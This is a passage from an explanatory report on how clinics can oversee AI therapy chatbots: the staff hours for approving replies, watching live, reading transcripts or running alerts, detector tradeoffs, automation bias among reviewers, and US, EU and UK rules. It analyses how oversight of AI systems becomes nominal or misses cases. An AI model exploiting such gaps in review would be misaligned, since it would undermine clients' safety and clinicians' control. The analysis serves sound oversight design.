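The last column matters because clients value an agent that answers at night. If the 20,000 replies were spread evenly through the week, approving them would keep two clinicians busy around the clock, so the clinic would need a third on duty for busy periods. Live watching would need two people on duty, and alerts would need one, even if that person had little to do.

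At a minute per reply, approval takes clinicians as long as writing to clients themselves in guided online therapy. Clients get 20 replies a week instead of one long message, but the clinic saves no labour. At four and a half minutes per reply, approval would take 1,500 hours a week, and the clinic might as well hire therapists. At ten seconds, it would take 56 hours, so one and a half clinicians could approve everything. But ten seconds is too short to read an exchange, so the approval would be nominal even if the clinic's records showed a licensed clinician signing off all 20,000 replies. For clinicians to review replies properly and still save labour compared with guided online therapy, each approval has to take between 18 seconds and a minute.

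Watching conversations live has similar limits. Clinicians who follow one conversation at a time would spend a total of 1,000 hours a week, more than the 833 hours that therapists would spend in weekly 50-minute sessions. Following ten conversations at once takes all of a clinician's time just for reading, with none left to think. Following five leaves about half the time free.

Reading transcripts is the fastest way for a person to review everything said in sessions. A clinic could cut the reading to ten hours a week by covering a rotating tenth of the transcripts, but it might then take ten weeks to reach a client whose treatment is going wrong.

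The clinic can also vary the arrangement by client. It could approve every reply to the 100 clients it worries about most (33 hours), read the transcripts of the other 900 (90 hours), and run alerts for everyone (6 hours). That adds up to about 129 hours, or 3.4 clinicians compared with 40 therapists. Each clinician would be responsible for nearly 300 clients, and a person would still read every word. The arrangement depends on the clinic choosing the right 100 clients.

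### What an alert system misses

Alerts seem to add almost no work in the table, but their value depends on the detector's accuracy. Suppose that each week 2% of clients, or 20 people, write something that needs urgent attention. Staff in the Therabot trial contacted participants over safety at about that rate, 15 times in 848 user-weeks. Suppose also that the detector judges each client's week as a whole, flags 90% of these clients, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would produce 67 alerts a week, 18 real and 49 false, and would miss two clients a week, or 104 cases a year.

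Developers can make a detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer clients, but it will then raise more false alarms. The table shows this tradeoff at three settings, assuming each alert takes five minutes to check.

| Share flagged: in danger / others | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 1% | 14 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 90% / 5% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 6 |
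| 95% / 20% | 19 | 1 | 196 | 18 |

The most sensitive setting takes 16 more hours of work each week than the least sensitive and finds five more clients in danger, which is a good use of the time. But clinicians who find that ten of every eleven alerts are false may start to dismiss them quickly and miss some of those extra clients.

Accuracy figures can also mislead, because their meaning depends on whether the detector judges messages or clients. If it wrongly flags 5% of messages instead of 5% of clients, it produces about 1,000 false alarms a week from the clinic's 20,000 client messages, and around 64% of clients would set off at least one. Checking the alerts would take 85 hours, nearly as long as reading every transcript, so the clinic would do better to read the transcripts and also find the clients the detector misses.

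A detector that scans clients' messages for danger also won't find the agent's own mistakes. If staff had to correct the agent's replies as often as Therabot's staff did, the invented clinic would have about 15 mistakes a week, many of them in answers to ordinary-looking questions.

Large companies can staff night cover more efficiently. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 staff hours a week, which is 28 times the work that alerts from 1,000 clients create. With 10,000 clients, checking alerts would take 56 of those hours, a third of the time on duty. A small clinic would probably share the service with others or buy it, so the person answering the alert would be a stranger to the client.

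### Whether reviewers keep using their own judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's work group cites a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians used a language model to help with diagnosis. All had been trained in how such models work and fail, but subtly wrong recommendations still misled them. The work group concludes that awareness is not enough and that protection has to come from how the work is organised.

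The closest evidence from mental health care concerns prescribing. In a 2021 experiment by Maia Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants chose treatments based on patient descriptions, sometimes with a recommendation from software. The recommendations did not improve their accuracy overall. Clinicians were less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a short, simple explanation than when they chose alone.

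Evidence from therapy is harder to interpret. The psychologist in the Swedish trial and the therapists at Talkspace changed little or nothing in the AI's drafts, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the clinicians checked them only lightly. Neither study tested this by planting mistakes to see whether the clinicians would find them.

A reviewer's attention is likely to fail because bad replies are rare. If the invented clinic's agent makes 15 serious mistakes in 20,000 replies, a reviewer who spends a minute on each reply will see a mistake about every 22 hours of work. Few people could stay alert through that. Robert Levenson, a contributor to the American Academy's volume, lists poor sustained attention and fatigue among the weaknesses of the humans who are supposed to protect clients from AI.

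The work group recommends that psychologists reason independently before they consult a model. This is sensible for a diagnosis or a treatment plan, which a therapist makes once and revises occasionally. It doesn't suit approving replies, because deciding what to say is most of the work of writing a reply, and a clinician who does that first saves little labour. The work group also points out that a psychologist can't notice an omission if she doesn't know what is missing. For example, a reviewer who reads a warm, sensible reply may not realise that the agent should have asked whether the client has pills in the house.

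A clinic can test its reviewers with little effort by slipping a few deliberately bad drafts into each reviewer's queue every day, stopping them before they reach a client, and counting how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who misses half of them needs a smaller workload or a different job. The clinic should also record how long each approval takes. If approvals average ten seconds, the clinic can tell that the oversight is nominal without reading the replies.

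### Whether there must always be a human

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences asked six contributors whether a human must always be in the loop. Its background note compares an unsupervised language model to an over-the-counter drug. If the model is used as therapy, the human in the loop should be a licensed clinician who prescribes it, monitors whether it works and manages any harm.

Only Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, says a human should stay involved indefinitely. His main reason is that nobody has shown that an AI can evaluate its own workings without bias, so outside human experts have to assess the results. This is a good argument for independent evaluation, but it doesn't show that a clinician has to follow each client, since an outside team could evaluate the system once a year from records. Kleinman also says that, as far as he knows, no evaluation of real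 outcomes has shown AI to be safe and effective in mental health care. The Therabot trial did measure outcomes, although its staff were watching the conversations.

Nicholas Jacobson, who led that trial, says yes for now. He thinks the amount of oversight should depend on the evidence that a particular system is safe and effective, and he wants regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set and enforce it through audits and mandatory reports. He accepts that oversight is expensive. He also sees a difficulty not covered in the table of hours: the agent and the therapist must work towards the same goals by compatible methods. He compares them to two outpatient providers treating the same patient, who need to coordinate, and he says most therapists won't do so. A clinician who reads transcripts for 300 clients would have no time to coordinate.

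Hank Greely, a law professor, would require a human until there is solid evidence that, for some kind of patient, AI alone works at least as well as AI with a human. He puts the burden of proof on those who promote AI. He can imagine such evidence emerging because human reviewers might interfere with treatment, for example by softening the upsetting messages that prolonged exposure therapy depends on. Whatever the evidence shows, he thinks people should still decide whether and how to use AI.

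Greely's test is harder to pass than it sounds, because only an enormous trial could detect a rise in suicide attempts. AI alone might match supervised AI at reducing symptoms long before anyone knew whether it was as safe. Greely recognizes that the safer option may not be the more effective one, but he doesn't say which should take priority.

Daniel Barron, a psychiatrist, thinks the amount of supervision an AI needs depends on the task. He says it could book follow-up appointments or give standard advice on sleep with little supervision, but would need a lot to make a definitive diagnosis. For each task, he would compare the AI with people doing the same job. This approach works well for separate tasks but less well for therapy, where a conversation about sleep can become one about suicide in a single message.

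Levenson asks the reverse question, whether a bot should always be in the loop. Few therapists have anyone check their work once they finish training. If software could reliably spot signs of suicide risk in recordings of ordinary sessions, he asks, would any client want a therapist without it? Such a detector is a poor substitute for a clinician's attention but might be a useful addition to it. False alarms would also be easier to resolve, because the therapist who gets the alert already knows the client.

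Alison Darcy, who founded the company behind Woebot, reports that professional bodies are calling for a human to be involved, but she doesn't say whether one always must be. She says companies should at least publish their rules for handling self-harm and substance use, check regularly whether the system's behaviour has changed, deliberately attack it to find its faults, and have separate policies for teenagers. These measures improve the system for all users, but they don't give an individual client someone to phone.

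### What US states require

Several US states have restricted AI therapy chatbots without waiting for the evidence that Greely wants. The new bans mostly rely on the states' power to license mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

Illinois was the first state with a full ban on AI therapy. Under its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, only a licensed professional may provide therapy. Professionals may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support, such as keeping notes and finding referrals. The client must agree in writing before AI records or transcribes a session. Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or "detect emotions or mental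 states", and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts. A violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

The act counts even reassurance as therapeutic communication, so in Illinois an agent can't talk to a clinic's clients, even if a clinician watches, reads the transcripts or waits for alerts. Having an agent draft replies for a clinician to approve and send may also be illegal, because the act limits supplementary support to tasks that don't involve therapeutic communication, and drafting a therapist's reply seems to involve it. The rule on mental states could also stop a therapist from using software that looks for suicidal intent, including the safety check on ordinary sessions that Levenson hopes for.

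The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) goes further in one respect by barring clinicians from using AI in care they give directly to a patient. They may use it for administrative tasks but must independently check any session notes it produces. Companies may not offer AI that they have "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and they face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. A general assistant is still allowed if its maker doesn't present it as a source of such care.

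Colorado is the only state here whose law defines a form of oversight. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), which took effect in August 2026, an AI may hold a therapeutic conversation only if the clinician takes part in real time. Reviewing the conversation afterwards doesn't count. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that Gretchen Rydin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it requires a licensed human to administer all psychotherapy, but the text is a little looser because it allows three-way conversations. A clinician who watches five conversations at once is probably not an active participant in any of them. At the invented clinic, joining every conversation would take clinicians 1,000 hours a week, more than the therapists' session time, so the rule removes any reason to use the agent to save labour.

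Colorado is more permissive about tools used between sessions. A therapist may recommend software for homework, journaling or safety planning if it doesn't diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly states that it is no substitute for clinical care. The man who practises exercises with a chatbot at weekends could probably keep doing so in Colorado, while in Illinois his therapist might be breaking the law by arranging it. Under the Colorado bill's consumer protection rules, therapists also aren't liable for defects that are the fault of the developer or the company that offers the system.

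Counts of the states with such laws differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, published by an app maker, lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy. Moen includes Utah, which permits mental health chatbots, and omits Colorado and Maine, probably because the list covers only laws that the app's staff had read on official sites. Tennessee's law is hardly a ban either, since by Moen's account it only stops companies from advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional.

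| State | Can an AI hold therapeutic conversations? | Oversight the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (2025) | No | A licensed professional conducts the therapy |
| Nevada (2025) | No, if it is built for mental health care | A clinician provides all direct care without AI |
| Utah (2025) | Yes | None; the chatbot must disclose that it is AI |
| Colorado (2026) | Only with a clinician taking part | Live participation |
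| Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont (2026) | Not as a service on its own | A licensed professional provides the therapy |
| Tennessee (2026) | Yes, if nobody advertises it as a professional | None |

California nearly joined them. Its legislature passed SB 903 by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have stopped providers from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations "without review and approval by a licensed professional", unless the FDA had cleared the tool for that use. The bill didn't specify whether the professional had to approve every reply or could approve the tool once. At the invented clinic, approving every reply would take 333 hours a week, while approving the tool once would take almost no time.

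The technology industry group TechNet objected that the bill would make clinicians a bottleneck for intake and screening tools (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). The final text, however, would have let AI give clients a standard questionnaire, score it and send the result to a clinician without prior approval. It would also have protected clinicians from discipline for faults in tools that their employer made them use.

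California does regulate companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation. A 2025 law requires platforms to remind users that they are not talking to a human (Newsday, 2025), and a 2026 law requires independent child safety audits (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). From January 2027, New York will ban a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour with under-18s (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Moen counts 12 companion chatbot laws in 11 states, which require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. This resembles the on-call arrangement without the clinician, because the software has to detect the danger, the user has to contact the crisis service, and nobody finds out whether they did.

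### The FDA, the EU and the UK

The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to treat a disorder. It has no general rule on how closely a clinician must supervise such a device, and decides product by product. When it asked outside advisers about generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, it had authorised none. SB 903 would have given FDA-cleared tools a way to avoid clinician approval, but this would not have helped clients until the FDA cleared one. Colorado has a similar exception, but it covers FDA-authorised products only if they don't diagnose or treat mental disorders, so a product authorised to treat depression would still need a clinician in every conversation there.

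The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to describing what an overseer must be able to do. For high-risk systems, people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it while it is in use. A therapy agent counts as high-risk if EU law treats it as a medical device that an outside body has to assess. The act lets the provider and the organisation using the system choose a form of oversight in proportion to the risk. Live monitoring would probably satisfy it, and alerts with someone ready to step in might too. Reading transcripts the next morning probably wouldn't, because the clinician couldn't stop anything in time. These duties will apply to medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious.

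The UK has no statute on AI therapy. Software that its maker intends to diagnose or treat a disorder is a medical device there too, so the manufacturer has to show that it is safe and monitor it after sale, but no clinician has to follow the conversations. Copying Illinois would also be hard, because British law doesn't protect the titles "psychotherapist" and "counsellor", and people with no training can use them. The UK would have to create a licence before it could restrict therapy to licensed therapists.
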